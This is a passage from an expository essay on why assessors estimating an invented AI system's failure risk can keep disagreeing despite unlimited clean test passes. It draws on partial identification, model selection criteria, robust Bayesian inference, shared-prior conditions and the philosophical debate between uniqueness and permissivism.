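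An assessor who keeps a false statistical model gets a narrower interval around the wrong value as data accumulate. *The Well-Tempered Likelihood* (Nachman and Thaler, 2026) proposes a correction for particle physicists, who often work with simulations they know are imperfect. The correction divides the usual test statistic by a measure of misfit, which widens the interval when the fit is poor. For the equally spaced scores, this measure would be the chi-squared total divided by two, or about 1.5, and the interval would become about 1.2 times as wide. In the study with 100 times as many people, the measure would be about 150. The corrected interval would be as wide as the corrected interval for the original 1,329 people, so more data would no longer create false precision. But the correction works only if the misfit shows up in the data.

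### Larger samples when the quantity is not identified

For the invented AI system, no misfit can show up, because the tests provide no information about q. The lowest possible risk per input, R, is zero. The highest, with p at its upper limit of 0.0003 after 10,000 clean passes and q at one, is

0.98 × 0.0003 + 0.02 × 1 ≈ 0.0203.

The range from 0 to 0.0203 is a valid 95% confidence interval for R, whatever the value of q. After another 990,000 tests, for a total of a million clean passes, the limit for p falls to 0.000003, but the upper end of the range for R falls only to about 0.0200.

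Assessors A, B and C each avoid this wide range by assuming something about q. A frequentist can imitate B by fixing q at 0.1, B's average, or imitate C by fixing it at 0.5, C's average.

| Assumption about q | Interval for R after 10,000 clean passes | Interval for R after 1,000,000 clean passes |
|---|---|---|
| q = p (A) | 0 to 0.0003 | 0 to 0.000003 |
| q = 0.1 (B) | 0.0020 to 0.0023 | 0.002000 to 0.002003 |
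| q = 0.5 (C) | 0.0100 to 0.0103 | 0.010000 to 0.010003 |
| None | 0 to 0.0203 | 0 to 0.0200 |

The three assessors' intervals become 100 times narrower, but the distances between them hardly change. All three analyses predict the same results on familiar inputs and fit them perfectly, so no test of fit can reject one and keep another. Using a base model doesn't resolve the disagreement either, because without an assumption about q the assessors have only the assumption-free range in the last row. That range is about 68 times as wide as A's interval after 10,000 tests and more than 6,000 times as wide after a million, compared with Copas and Eguchi's minimum factor of √2.

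*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves a general version of this result for groups of AI agents that work together. In its example, each of three agents succeeds on 60% of tasks, and any two of them both succeed on 46.5%. All three could then succeed together on anywhere from 33.0% to 46.5% of tasks. The one-factor Gaussian copula, a popular statistical model that attributes the overlap between the agents' failures to a single shared cause, gives 39.2%. If the true figure is 33.0%, an assessor who uses this model will calculate a lower confidence limit that moves towards 39.2% as results accumulate, and the chance that the limit is at or below the true figure will fall to zero. More testing therefore makes the guarantee worse, and the figures the assessor used do not reveal the problem.

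*Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) considers researchers who use a trial in one population to estimate a treatment's effect in another, when the two populations differ in ways the trial does not reveal. As the paper's simulations increased the trial from 200 to 5,000 people, the share of conventional intervals that covered the true effect fell from about 50% to under 10%. Bounds that allowed for a limited difference between the populations covered it almost every time. In a related comparison, these bounds were about three and a half times as wide as the conventional interval, although bounds with hardly any assumptions were five times wider still.

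A new kind of result can narrow such a range. In the three-agent example, an assessor could run all three agents on the same tasks and count how often they all succeeded. Partial information also helps. Using real results from a four-stage system, Bhardwaj and colleagues added figures for how often each group of three stages succeeded together. This shrank the range of possible success rates for the whole system by 85.7% and raised the rate they could guarantee from 24.6% to 41.2%.

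Assessors can also look for an assumption weaker than A's that they all accept. As *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) explains, stronger assumptions give narrower ranges but are harder to believe. Suppose A, B and C agreed only that the system fails at most ten times as often on unfamiliar inputs as on familiar ones. Then R could be at most 1.18p, or about 0.00035 after 10,000 clean passes, and further tests would lower that limit. But B and C would have to abandon their estimates of q to accept that assumption, and the test results don't require them to. If they refuse, how anyone should act on a range of 0 to 2% is a question for decision theory.

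### Choosing one statistical model, or averaging several

Many statisticians would object that analysts need not treat all acceptable statistical models as equals. They can rank them by a formal criterion and use the best. Two criteria are especially common, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

AIC = −2 ln L + 2k

BIC = −2 ln L + k ln n

Here L is the highest likelihood the statistical model can achieve on the data, k is its number of adjustable parameters and n is the number of observations. Lower scores are better. Both criteria reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters, which tend to improve the fit even when they capture only noise. The BIC's penalty is heavier in all but the smallest samples and grows with n.

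The two criteria can select different models for the heart-disease table when two assessors are choosing between the base model, which has four parameters, and the one in which risk rises only at the top, which has two. The base model fits better, lowering −2 ln L by about 4.7. The AIC penalty for the two extra parameters is 4, so the AIC selects the base model and a risk of 6.0% to 13.6%. The BIC penalty is about 14.4, so the BIC selects the simpler model and a risk of 4.6% to 7.2%. Both criteria would select the equally spaced scores if the assessors included them, so the result also depends on which models they consider. Evaluators face similar choices when they fit curves to an AI system's test results.

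Sterner and Lidgard (2024), in *Objectivity and Underdetermination in Statistical Model Selection*, argue that the right criterion depends partly on whether the true distribution is among the candidates. They describe four views a scientist could hold:

1. One of the candidates contains the true distribution.
2. None of them does, but some other finite set of statistical models would.
3. No finite set would, but an endless series of increasingly complex ones could come as close as desired.
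4. Not even an endless series would contain it.

If the first view is correct, the prediction errors of someone using the BIC will eventually shrink as fast as the best method allows, whatever the true distribution is. On the other three views, the AIC has this advantage instead. A cautious analyst might care more about the worst case across all possible truths. By that standard, the AIC is best on the third and fourth views, and the BIC is never best. Mathematicians have proved that no criterion of this type can have both advantages on every view. Newer methods that switch between the AIC and the BIC according to the data still do not achieve both.

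The data sometimes show which view is correct. If every candidate fits badly, for example, the first view is hard to maintain. Sterner and Lidgard say that when the evidence is inconclusive, scientists fall back on general beliefs about whether nature is simple or complex. Two scientists with the same data and candidates can then choose different criteria for defensible reasons and disagree about which candidate the evidence supports.

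Their case study is a long dispute about how species change. Palaeontologists have measured traits such as tooth width in several hundred fossil lineages to find out whether each trait stayed much the same, changed steadily in one direction or wandered at random. One group chose the model with the best AIC score. Another required the best model to score clearly better than the second best, and later researchers added tests of fit or controlled the rate of false positives. These methods give conflicting answers for some lineages, but nobody knows how much the conflicts affect the larger question of whether evolution happens mainly in short bursts.

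Even assessors who agree on a criterion for choosing a statistical model have to account for having used it. An ordinary confidence interval assumes that the analyst chose the model before seeing the data. Leeb and Pötscher (2005), in *Model Selection and Inference*, warn that ignoring the selection step leads to invalid conclusions. They also argue that large samples do not remove the problem, even if the criterion is consistent, meaning that it eventually finds the correct candidate.

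The difficulty comes from effects that are hard to detect. Suppose one candidate leaves out a factor. If the factor's effect is tiny, leaving it out does little harm, and if the effect is large, the criterion will almost always include it. But when the effect is about as large as the sampling error, the criterion includes it in some samples and omits it in others, and each omission can shift the estimate by as much as the width of the interval. A larger sample makes smaller effects detectable, but at any sample size the problem remains for effects of some size.

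In simulations for *Uniformly valid confidence intervals post-model-selection* (2016), 90% confidence intervals that ignored the model-selection step covered their target as little as 68% of the time. Intervals that allowed for selection were about twice as wide. *Can One Estimate The Unconditional Distribution of Post-Model-Selection Estimators?* (2007) proves that even a large sample does not guarantee that analysts can accurately calculate how imprecise the selected estimate is, and extends the result to most and possibly all selection methods.

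Some results are more encouraging. *Risk and resampling under model uncertainty* (2008) finds that if the true parameters stay fixed as the sample grows, the average squared error after consistent selection stays within a limit. This helps less with a single sample, because the analyst does not know whether it contains one of the awkward effects. *On Various Confidence Intervals Post-Model-Selection* (Leeb, Pötscher and Ewald, 2014) finds that ordinary intervals come fairly close to their stated coverage if the target is redefined to depend on the selected statistical model. If two assessors select different models, their intervals then no longer contradict each other, but only because the assessors are estimating different quantities rather than the same risk.

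Instead of choosing one model, an analyst can average the estimates from several, usually giving more weight to the models that fit better. Pötscher (2006), in *The distribution of model averaging estimators and an impossibility result*, studied one such method with two candidate models. The averaged estimate approaches the truth at the usual rate, but no one can reliably estimate how it varies from sample to sample, which a confidence interval requires.

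The result also depends on the weights. Copas and Eguchi averaged the two body-fat analyses that gave non-overlapping intervals of 13.67% to 15.84% and 15.98% to 17.45%. With equal prior weights, the combined interval was 13.87% to 17.52%, which covers most of both. Putting all the weight on one analysis gives that analysis's interval again. The combined interval reflects the uncertainty more honestly than either original, but the equal weights are an assumption. Copas and Eguchi note that earlier researchers who used equal weights on the same data gave no substantive reason for them.

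Neither selection nor averaging helps decide between A, B and C. Their frequentist analyses each have one adjustable parameter, p, and give the test results the same likelihood, so they have equal AIC scores and equal BIC scores. Averaging with equal weights would put R at about 0.004, while putting 90% of the weight on A and 5% each on B and C would put it at about 0.0006. A million more clean passes on familiar inputs would not justify changing either set of weights.

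## The Bayesian case that some disagreements outlast any amount of data

A frequentist who wants to imitate B or C has to fix q at a single value, whereas a Bayesian can spread probability over every value of q and revise it as results arrive. Updating this way doesn't settle the dispute between A, B and C, because the likelihood of the test results depends only on p. The results can change an assessor's opinion about q only through what that assessor already believed about how q relates to p.

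### What the clean passes change

Suppose all three assessors share a uniform prior for p. After n clean passes, their posterior is Beta(1, n + 1), which has a mean of 1/(n + 2). That is about 0.0001 after 10,000 passes.

B and C treat p and q as independent, so each of them starts with a joint prior that is the prior for p multiplied by the prior for q. Bayes' rule then gives

posterior for p and q ∝ [prior for p × (1 − p)ⁿ] × [prior for q].

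The results enter only the first bracket, so B still expects q to be 0.1 and C still expects it to be 0.5, however large n becomes. For B and C, the expected risk per input is 0.98 times the mean of p plus 0.02 times the mean of q. For A, who assumes that q equals p, it is the mean of p.

| Clean passes | A's expected risk | B's expected risk | C's expected risk | B's figure divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
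| 0 | 0.5 | 0.492 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.0098 | 0.0116 | 0.0196 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0021 | 0.0101 | 21 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0020 | 0.0100 | 2,000 |

Before the first test, A and C expected the same risk and B expected nearly the same. Their estimates diverged as they correctly updated on results that all three accepted. The ratio of B's estimate to A's keeps growing because A's falls towards zero while B's settles at 0.002. The difference between B and C is 0.008 in every row. If a regulator tolerated one failure per 1,000 inputs, A would judge the system well within the limit after 10,000 passes, B and C would judge it over the limit, and another 990,000 passes would not change any of those verdicts.

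None of this contradicts the merging theorem, which covers only forecasts of further test results. A, B and C agree on those forecasts from the start. They all give the next test prompt a 1/(n + 2) chance of producing a failure, and they give the same probability to every longer sequence of passes and failures.

### When assessors are unsure what a signal means

Assessors who share the same data can fail to agree even when each expects the data to reveal the truth. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, study two people who watch the same endless sequence of signals to learn which of two states the world is in. For an AI system, the states could be "safe" and "unsafe", and the signals could be passes and failures on a test.

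The standard theory assumes that both people know how often each state produces each signal. In a simple case of learning, similar to one Liang uses, a safe system passes 75% of tests and an unsafe one passes 25%. Each pass then triples the odds that the system is safe, and each failure divides them by three. In the long run the pass rate must be close to 75% or 25%, so both people learn whether the system is safe, and they agree.

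Acemoglu and colleagues object to what the theory implies about any other pass rate. If the system passes 60 tests out of 100, the odds in favour of "safe" rise by a factor of 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. After 60,000 passes out of 100,000, the two people would be even more certain, although neither kind of system should produce that rate. They would always attribute the discrepancy to chance and never question their assumptions about the test. Real investigators do question such assumptions. For example, radioactive residue at one site may be strong evidence that a country has a secret nuclear weapons programme, and residue at three sites may look conclusive, but residue in every building in the country would suggest that something is wrong with the measurements.

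In their alternative, both people give some probability to every long-run pass rate, whether the system is safe or unsafe. Each thinks the signals very probably work as expected, with a pass rate inside a narrow band around a best guess. Each also gives a small probability, ε, to the signals being uninformative, so that any pass rate is as likely from an unsafe system as from a safe one. The two people's best guesses differ slightly, and their bands do not overlap.

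In an invented example, ε is 1% and each band is half a percentage point wide. The first person's best guess is that a safe system passes 75% of tests, and the second's is 76%. By symmetry, they expect an unsafe system to pass 25% and 24%. Both start out giving the system a 50% chance of being safe. If the pass rate settles at 75%, it lies inside the first person's band for a safe system, and that person becomes almost certain that the system is safe. The same rate lies outside both of the second person's bands, so the second person concludes that the tests are uninformative and goes back to 50%. If the rate settles at 76%, the second person becomes almost certain and the first goes back to 50%. Before the testing begins, each person is about 99% sure of learning the truth and equally sure that the other will not. Although they start with the same opinion about safety and almost the same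 opinion about the tests, they expect to end up about 50 percentage points apart.

Making ε and the bands smaller does not remove the gap. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that for every version of the standard theory, some arbitrarily small uncertainty of this kind leaves both people nearly certain that they will always disagree by more than a fixed amount. If they start with different opinions, such as a one-third and a two-thirds chance that the system is safe, then under some such uncertainty the gap persists at every possible pass rate. In the band example, it stays at about a third or more. Each person can still learn despite a little uncertainty about the signals, because learning requires confidence only in their own statistical model. Agreement also requires each to be confident that the other will learn.

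A critic might say that more passes should never count against safety, which rules out the second person's retreat to 50%. Even with that restriction, the two people can see a real chance that their disagreement will last, though without being nearly certain of it.

Not all uncertainty about signals has this effect. Acemoglu and colleagues trace the difference to the tails of each person's distribution, meaning how quickly their probabilities fall as the pass rate moves away from their best guess. Suppose the first person expects a safe system to pass 70% of tests and an unsafe one to pass 30%, while the second expects 90% and 10%. If the pass rate settles at 70%, the second person's estimate is off by 20 points if the system is safe and by 60 points if it is unsafe. How far the result moves them toward believing the system is safe depends on how much less likely they considered the larger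 error.

- **Exponential tails**, such as those of the normal distribution, preserve agreement. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the second person considers the 60-point error about nine million times less likely than the 20-point error. Halving the standard deviation makes this ratio vastly larger. As the uncertainty shrinks, the second person becomes certain that the system is safe and so agrees with the first.
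- **Polynomial tails**, such as those of the Pareto and t-distributions, do not. If the probability density falls with the square of the distance, the 60-point error is one-ninth as likely as the 20-point error, and shrinking the uncertainty leaves that ratio unchanged. Someone who started at 50% ends up 90% sure that the system is safe, while the first person is almost certain.

Polynomial tails can arise from ordinary assumptions. Someone who believes that errors follow a normal distribution but is unsure how spread out they are ends up with a t-distribution, which has such tails. With these tails, though, the size of the disagreement depends heavily on how far apart the two best guesses were. For guesses of 75% and 76%, the same calculation gives a gap of less than a tenth of a percentage point. The 50-point gap in the earlier example depends on the sharp edges of the bands. The tail condition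 does not cover that example because it applies only when each person's likelihood ratios converge uniformly as the uncertainty shrinks.

The disagreement may also take a very long time to appear. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the standard theory predicts agreement, two people with only slight uncertainty about the signals will hold similar opinions for a long time before they diverge. In the band example, suppose the observed pass rate is exactly 75% throughout. After 10,000 tests, the second person is still about 99.9% sure that the system is safe, because chance could easily explain a one-point shortfall. If the evaluation stopped there, the two people would agree. After 100,000 tests, chance is no longer a plausible explanation, and the second person's confidence is back to 50%.

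Neither person's prior rules anything out, so the merging theorem applies and they come to agree about future pass rates. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that an economist judging a policy wants to know what that policy will do, which is different from forecasting other researchers' estimates of similar policies.

### Where Bayesian and frequentist intervals part

The test results in the band example carry information about safety, but the invented AI system's results carry none about q beyond what they reveal about p. The latter would be true even if B and C had not treated p and q as independent. Any joint prior consists of a prior for p and a conditional prior for q, which is the set of probabilities an assessor would give to values of q if they knew p. Test results can revise only the prior for p, because once p is fixed, every value of q makes the results equally probable. A's conditional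 prior puts all its weight on q = p, while B's is Beta(1,9) whatever p is.

The part of the prior that data cannot revise affects intervals as well as averages. For an identified quantity, the choice of prior usually stops mattering in large samples, and a Bayesian's interval ends up close to a frequentist's. For a quantity that is not identified, *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Moon and Schorfheide, 2012) compares a frequentist confidence set with a Bayesian credible set, which contains a stated share of the posterior probability. In large samples, the confidence set extends past the edges of the estimated identified set, while the smallest credible set with the stated share leaves part of it out.

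The invented case follows this pattern. After a million clean passes, the estimated identified set for R runs from 0 to 0.02. The frequentist interval with no assumption about q runs slightly further, from 0 to 0.020003, to allow for sampling error in p. B's 95% credible interval stops at about 0.0057 and A's at 0.000003. Even C's interval, which comes from a uniform prior, can leave out a twentieth of the range.

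B's shorter interval is legitimate as a statement of B's opinion. It excludes a risk of 0.015 because the system would have to fail on about three-quarters of unfamiliar inputs, which B considered very unlikely from the start. If the system does fail that often, B's interval will miss the true risk in almost every repetition of a large test. A frequentist interval cannot exclude a risk of 0.015 on those grounds, because it has to cover the truth at the stated rate for every value of q. More tests on familiar inputs will not bring the two intervals together.

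Moon and Schorfheide recommend publishing an estimate of the identified set and information about the conditional prior alongside the credible set. B would then report "0 to 0.0057" together with the range from 0 to 0.02 and the Beta(1,9) prior for q, so that a reader could see how much of B's precision came from the tests.

C's uniform prior puts the expected failure rate on unfamiliar inputs at 50%, so C can't avoid the problem by calling the prior neutral. Someone could express ignorance just as well by treating every order of magnitude of q between one in a million and one as equally likely. That prior has a mean of about 0.07 and would put the expected risk after 10,000 passes at about 0.0015, compared with C's 0.0101. If the tests had included unfamiliar inputs, the results would soon have made the choice between these priors unimportant. Economists have had the same problem in studies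 of monetary policy, where many used supposedly non-informative priors for the part of the analysis that the data could not revise. Christiane Baumeister and James Hamilton warned in 2015 that this practice can make results look more precise than they are.

### Replacing one prior with a set

One Bayesian response is to stop choosing a conditional prior for q. In *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021) keep a single prior for whatever the data can revise and combine it with every possible conditional prior for the rest. They apply Bayes' rule to each combination and report what holds across all the resulting posteriors.

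For a claim such as "R is at most 0.01", they report a lower and an upper probability, which are the smallest and largest probabilities that any posterior in the set gives the claim. In the invented case, R can lie anywhere from 0.98p to 0.98p + 0.02 for each value of p. The lower probability is the posterior probability that p has a value for which the claim holds across that whole range. The upper probability is the posterior probability that p has a value for which the claim holds somewhere in the range.

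| Claim after 10,000 clean passes | A | B | C | All conditional priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R is at most 0.01 | Over 99.9% | 99.8% | About 50% | 0% to 100% |
| R is at most 0.021 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Anyone can safely make the second claim, whatever they think about q. Confidence in the first comes entirely from the conditional prior, so A and B can be nearly certain of it while C thinks it about as likely to be true as false.

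The set of posteriors also gives a range of expected risks, from 0.0001 to 0.0201. A 95% robust credible region, which contains at least 95% of the probability under every posterior in the set, runs from 0 to 0.0203, the same as the frequentist interval with no assumption about q. Giacomini and Kitagawa prove that the two approaches converge in this way in large samples, under some regularity conditions and provided the identified set has no gaps. The conflict that Moon and Schorfheide described came from the part of the prior that data cannot revise, and it disappears when no one has to choose that part.

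They also propose measuring a chosen prior's contribution as the fraction by which it shortens the robust region. After 10,000 passes, A's assumption removes about 98.5% of the width, B's prior about 72% and C's about 6%. Because the measure covers only the width of an interval, C's prior scores low even though nearly all of C's expected risk of 0.0101 comes from it.

When Giacomini and Kitagawa applied the method to a standard analysis of monetary policy, every 90% robust region they reported included zero. They found that when they restricted only the direction of some effects, the unrevisable prior largely determined the conventional Bayesian results. Also setting some effects to zero narrowed the range and made the choice of prior matter less.

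The main drawback is that the full set includes priors nobody holds. One of them assigns probability 1 to the system failing on every unfamiliar input, and it alone determines the upper end of the range. Giacomini and Kitagawa take no position on whether an analyst should use one prior or many, but in earlier work with Harald Uhlig they acknowledged that either extreme can misrepresent what a researcher knows. *Estimation under Ambiguity* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig, 2019) proposes a middle course that starts from a probabilistic belief about the unidentified part but still uses a set of priors. For example, an assessor who thought that q was probably near 10% might consider every prior with a mean between 5% and 20%. After 10,000 passes, the expected risk would then lie between 0.0011 and 0.0041. Two assessors could still disagree about those limits, and tests on familiar inputs would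 not help them agree.

A set of priors does not determine what to do either. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) notes that researchers often use such sets to make decisions when the data do not identify the quantity that matters. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) favours them because, even with unlimited data, a decision rule based on a single prior depends on the part of that prior that data cannot revise. With the full set, a decision-maker finds the worst q for each value of p and averages the resulting losses over the posterior for p. But people can define the worst case by loss or by regret, which is how much worse an action turns out than the best available one.

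Suppose, in another invented example, that releasing the AI system is worthwhile if R is below 0.015. Someone who minimises the worst expected loss would withhold it, because the expected risk could be as high as 0.0201. Someone who minimises the worst expected regret would release it, because wrongly releasing it could do about 0.005 of net harm per input, while wrongly withholding it could forgo a benefit of about 0.015. Two people can therefore accept the same set of posteriors and make opposite decisions.

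### Whether the opinions could share a prior

Before trying to settle a dispute by exchanging evidence, assessors could check whether their opinions might have come from a single prior. If so, their disagreement may reflect only differences in what they know. Biesel, McSwiggen and colleagues (2025) examine when this is possible in *Topological Obstructions to Shared Priors*. Two people could have started from the same prior if and only if, after ruling out everything that either of them has ruled out, they would give the same probabilities to what remains. In a group of three or more, every pair may pass this test even though no single prior fits the whole group.

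Their example concerns three people trying to identify a metal, each with a different clue:

| Metal | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | 20% | Ruled out | 30% |
| Iron | 30% | 20% | Ruled out |
| Bismuth | Ruled out | 30% | 20% |
| Aluminium | 50% | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Copper | Ruled out | 50% | Ruled out |
| Gold | Ruled out | Ruled out | 50% |

Any two of them could pool their clues and agree, because only one metal would be left. Yet no single prior could produce all three opinions. It would have to make iron more probable than platinum to match the first person's opinion, bismuth more probable than iron to match the second's, and platinum more probable than bismuth to match the third's.

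If there were a seventh metal that all three considered possible, checking each pair would be enough. To find the general condition, Biesel and colleagues draw a point for each person, a line between any two who share a possibility, and a filled triangle for any three who share one. Checking pairs is guaranteed to work exactly when the drawing has no hole, and here the three lines form an empty triangle. A fourth person who considered only platinum, iron and bismuth possible would fill the hole. Biesel and colleagues show that this person would conflict with at least one of the others, whatever probabilities the fourth person chose.

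B and C are a simpler case. On the shared record alone, they consider the same values of q possible but give them different probabilities, so no shared prior could have produced both opinions. A shared prior becomes possible if B knows something that C does not. For example, if B had privately watched the system handle eight unfamiliar inputs without a failure, both opinions could have come from C's prior. If C would move to B's figure after learning everything B knows, B should share the evidence. Sharing it will not end the dispute if the evidence is B's experience with other AI systems and C considers that irrelevant to this one.

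This test assumes that everyone updates by Bayes' rule and describes the possibilities in the same way. *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (2026) shows that even fully Bayesian people with a common prior can end up with different posteriors when they cannot distinguish noise in the messages they receive from differences in the underlying evidence. The proposed remedies are to remove the noise or to tell people how much of it there is. Assessors who exchange complete test records are less exposed to this problem than those who rely on one another's summaries.

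### The objection to A's prior

Someone who accepts all of this could still blame the dispute on A's prior, which gives zero probability to any difference between p and q. No evidence could ever change that. If the system failed on the first unfamiliar input it received, A would raise the estimate of both rates from about 0.0001 to about 0.0002 and still believe they were equal. A Bayesian who wants to learn from experience should avoid being that certain, so this is a good objection to A's prior as it stands.

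A can meet it by changing the prior slightly. Suppose A now puts 99% of the prior weight on q = p and the other 1% on C's view, in which q could be anything. This prior rules nothing out, so A can now learn that the rates differ. A failure on the first unfamiliar input after 10,000 clean passes would cut A's confidence that the rates are equal from 99% to about 2%. Clean passes on familiar inputs, however, leave it at 99%, because they are equally probable on both views. A's expected risk after 10,000 passes is now about 0.0002, so B's figure is about 10 times as high. After a million passes B's figure is about 20 times as high, and the ratio stays there instead of growing without limit, so more clean passes on familiar inputs would not end the disagreement.

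Removing A would not produce agreement either, because C's expected risk would still be about five times B's. B and C can also be criticized for believing that even a million clean passes would provide no evidence about unfamiliar inputs, although the same AI system handles both familiar and unfamiliar ones. A could reasonably find this belief as hard to accept as B and C find A's original certainty.

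A critic might still say that 99% is far too much weight to put on equal failure rates. The test results cannot support that criticism, because the revised A gave them the same probability in advance as B and C did. The critic would need other evidence, such as records of how much the failure rates of earlier AI systems rose on inputs unlike those in their tests.

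## Whether both assessors can be rational

B and C can follow Bayes' rule forever without agreeing about q. One or both of their opinions may still be unreasonable, because someone can apply the rule correctly to a foolish prior. If the shared evidence allows only one rational opinion about q, at least one of them should change their mind, even though neither has miscalculated. If it allows several, B and C may both be rational.

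### Uniqueness and permissivism

Uniqueness is the view that a body of evidence allows at most one rational attitude to any claim. Permissivism is the denial of that view. Permissivists need only hold that some evidence allows more than one rational attitude, so they can agree that everyone should give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads. An attitude can be belief, disbelief, suspended judgment or an exact probability. Uniqueness is most demanding when it covers probabilities, which AI risk assessors often state.

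Titelbaum and Kopec, in *Plausible Permissivism*, distinguish two versions of uniqueness. Under the interpersonal version, there is at most one rational attitude for everyone with the same evidence. Under the intrapersonal version, there is at most one for each person, but it can differ between people. Many Bayesians accept only the intrapersonal version. They think people can rationally start from different priors, but each person must then update their own prior consistently. B's prior commits B to expecting a 10% failure rate on unfamiliar inputs, and C's commits C to 50%. B could not rationally report 10% to the developer and 50% to a regulator on the same evidence.

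Permissivists can reject some priors. Titelbaum and Kopec quote the philosopher Patrick Suppes on a man who has bought grapes at a shop fifteen times and never found them rotten. Suppes thought it unreasonable for this man to give rotten grapes a probability of two-thirds, but would not say which probability was best. Titelbaum, however, accepts any prior that obeys the laws of probability. On that view, even A's original certainty that q equals p would be rational.

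A more moderate permissivist has to limit the range of estimates that the evidence permits. *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* argues that permissivists cannot explain why that range is as wide as it is. Someone who allowed B and C to expect failure rates of 10% and 50%, but did not allow a third assessor to expect 95%, would need to say where the limit is and why.

Uniqueness has a similar difficulty. Without results from unfamiliar inputs, it is hard to see which exact prior for q the evidence could require, since even C's uniform prior is not neutral. Smith (2023) notes in *Permissivism*, a survey of the debate, that defenders of uniqueness can reply that the only rational attitude is sometimes a range of probabilities. For q, that range might run from zero to one. B and C would then both be wrong, because each holds a more precise opinion than the evidence supports.

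### White's arguments for uniqueness

Much of the current debate began with *Epistemic Permissiveness*, a 2005 paper by the philosopher Roger White. White argues there, among other things, that the same evidence cannot support both a claim and its opposite, so it cannot make both beliefs rational. Permissivists answer that evidence supports a claim only relative to a prior or some other standard for judging evidence. The chance that q is below 0.2, for example, is 87% relative to B's prior and 20% relative to C's.

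White also argues that permissivism would let people ignore evidence. Suppose two people rationally give a claim probabilities of 60% and 50%, and new evidence should raise these to 70% and 60%. If 60% is still a rational opinion, the first person could apparently disregard the evidence and stay at 60%. Titelbaum and Kopec reply that 60% is now rational only for the second person, because the first person's prior requires 70%. White's argument therefore supports intrapersonal uniqueness but not interpersonal uniqueness.

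The most discussed charge is that a merely permitted belief is arbitrary. White imagines someone with no evidence about a claim who takes one of two pills at random. One makes people believe the claim and the other makes them believe its opposite. Anyone who remembered taking the pill would realise that their new belief was no more likely to be true than the alternative. White thinks people are in the same position if they believe a claim while accepting that their evidence equally permits the opposite belief.

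In another of White's examples, a student wants to know whether a claim is true and already has all the relevant evidence. Teachers at MIT would train the student to judge that the evidence supports the claim, and teachers at Berkeley would train them to judge that it supports the opposite. If both ways of judging are rational, the student might as well choose between the universities by their weather. B and C could face the same challenge if each got their prior from their first employer and would hold the other's opinion if they had swapped jobs.

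### Reliable methods that sometimes conflict

Titelbaum and Kopec point out that the student in White's example knows about both universities, while people already studying at each may know only about their own. The student therefore has more evidence than the others and might have to suspend judgment even if they did not. This reply doesn't apply to B and C, because they know each other's assumptions.

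Their other reply does apply to B and C. Luck also determines which evidence people come across. White, for example, once learned the year of David Hume's birth by opening a book at random, and saw no problem with believing it. Defenders of uniqueness might say that this kind of luck is harmless because evidence usually points towards the truth. Titelbaum and Kopec respond that the same may be true of methods of judging evidence. If most available methods are reliable, someone who gets one by chance will probably get a reliable one.

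They illustrate this with an imaginary room of ten people who have the same evidence but reason about it differently. On every question, nine people reach the right answer and the tenth reaches the opposite one. Nobody can predict who will dissent next, and in the long run each person is right 90% of the time. Titelbaum and Kopec argue that each can rationally accept their own answer, even though they know that someone in the room has rationally reached the opposite one. The pill, by comparison, would be right only half the time. Titelbaum and Kopec see a real-world parallel in the groups that make climate forecasts for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which analyse roughly the same evidence in different ways and could have similar long-run accuracy.

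The people in the room have an established track record, but B and C have none for predicting failures on unfamiliar inputs, so neither can tell whether their prior resembles a method from the room or one of White's pills. Titelbaum and Kopec suggest that people may be entitled to trust their methods until they find a reason not to, and that evolution and culture may have eliminated many unreliable ones. That is plausible for everyday judgments, but evolution and culture have had little chance to eliminate bad priors about new AI systems.

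The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield gives a different answer to the charge of arbitrariness. She argues that rational people regard their own standards as more accurate than the alternatives. B and C both meet this condition. Suppose they judge an estimate of q by its squared error. By B's probabilities, B's estimate of 10% has an expected squared error of about 0.008, compared with 0.168 for C's estimate of 50%. By C's probabilities, C's estimate has an expected squared error of about 0.083, compared with 0.243 for B's. Each can explain why they prefer their own figure.

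But any prior, including one that nobody should accept, would favour its own average in this way. Smith objects that, on Schoenfield's view, people cannot step back and question their own standards, since they can assess those standards only by using them.

### Underdetermination in science

Permissivists can also appeal to real disagreements among scientists. Jackson and LaFore (2024), in *Permissivism, Underdetermination, and Evidence*, discuss the plates and spikes along the back of the dinosaur *Stegosaurus*. Some palaeobiologists think they regulated body temperature, others that they were for defence, and others that they helped the animals recognise one another. The experts have the same evidence, and Jackson and LaFore see no reason to call any of them irrational. They note that philosophers of science widely accept underdetermination by current evidence, and argue that permissivism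 in its basic form is the same idea.

Jackson and LaFore add that evidence alone can fail to settle what a person should believe, even when the evidence and that person's other assumptions together do settle it. The evidence permits estimates of both 10% and 50%, but B cannot switch between them at will because B's prior fixes the estimate at 10%. Their reply works for any version of permissivism in which something besides evidence, such as a prior or a scientist's background assumptions, fixes a single attitude for each person.

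Their scientific examples are less decisive. Evidence can fit several theories without making it rational to believe any of them. A defender of uniqueness could say that the palaeobiologists should all suspend judgment, or all divide their confidence among the three theories in the same way. Smith also cites the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne's warning that readers of such examples may call a disagreement reasonable because the people in it seem generally reasonable, without having judged whether each opinion is justified.

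Likewise, B and C's competence and lack of errors don't show that either was justified in holding such a precise opinion about q to begin with.

### What to do when an equally informed colleague disagrees

Even if B and C were both rational before they compared opinions, each has now learned that the other disagrees. According to the conciliatory view, people should move significantly towards the opinion of a peer, meaning someone in an equally good position to judge, while the steadfast view allows them to keep their own opinion. In a standard example in favour of conciliation, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one calculates that each share is $43 while the other gets $45. Both should become less confident, because at least one of them has made a mistake and neither knows who.

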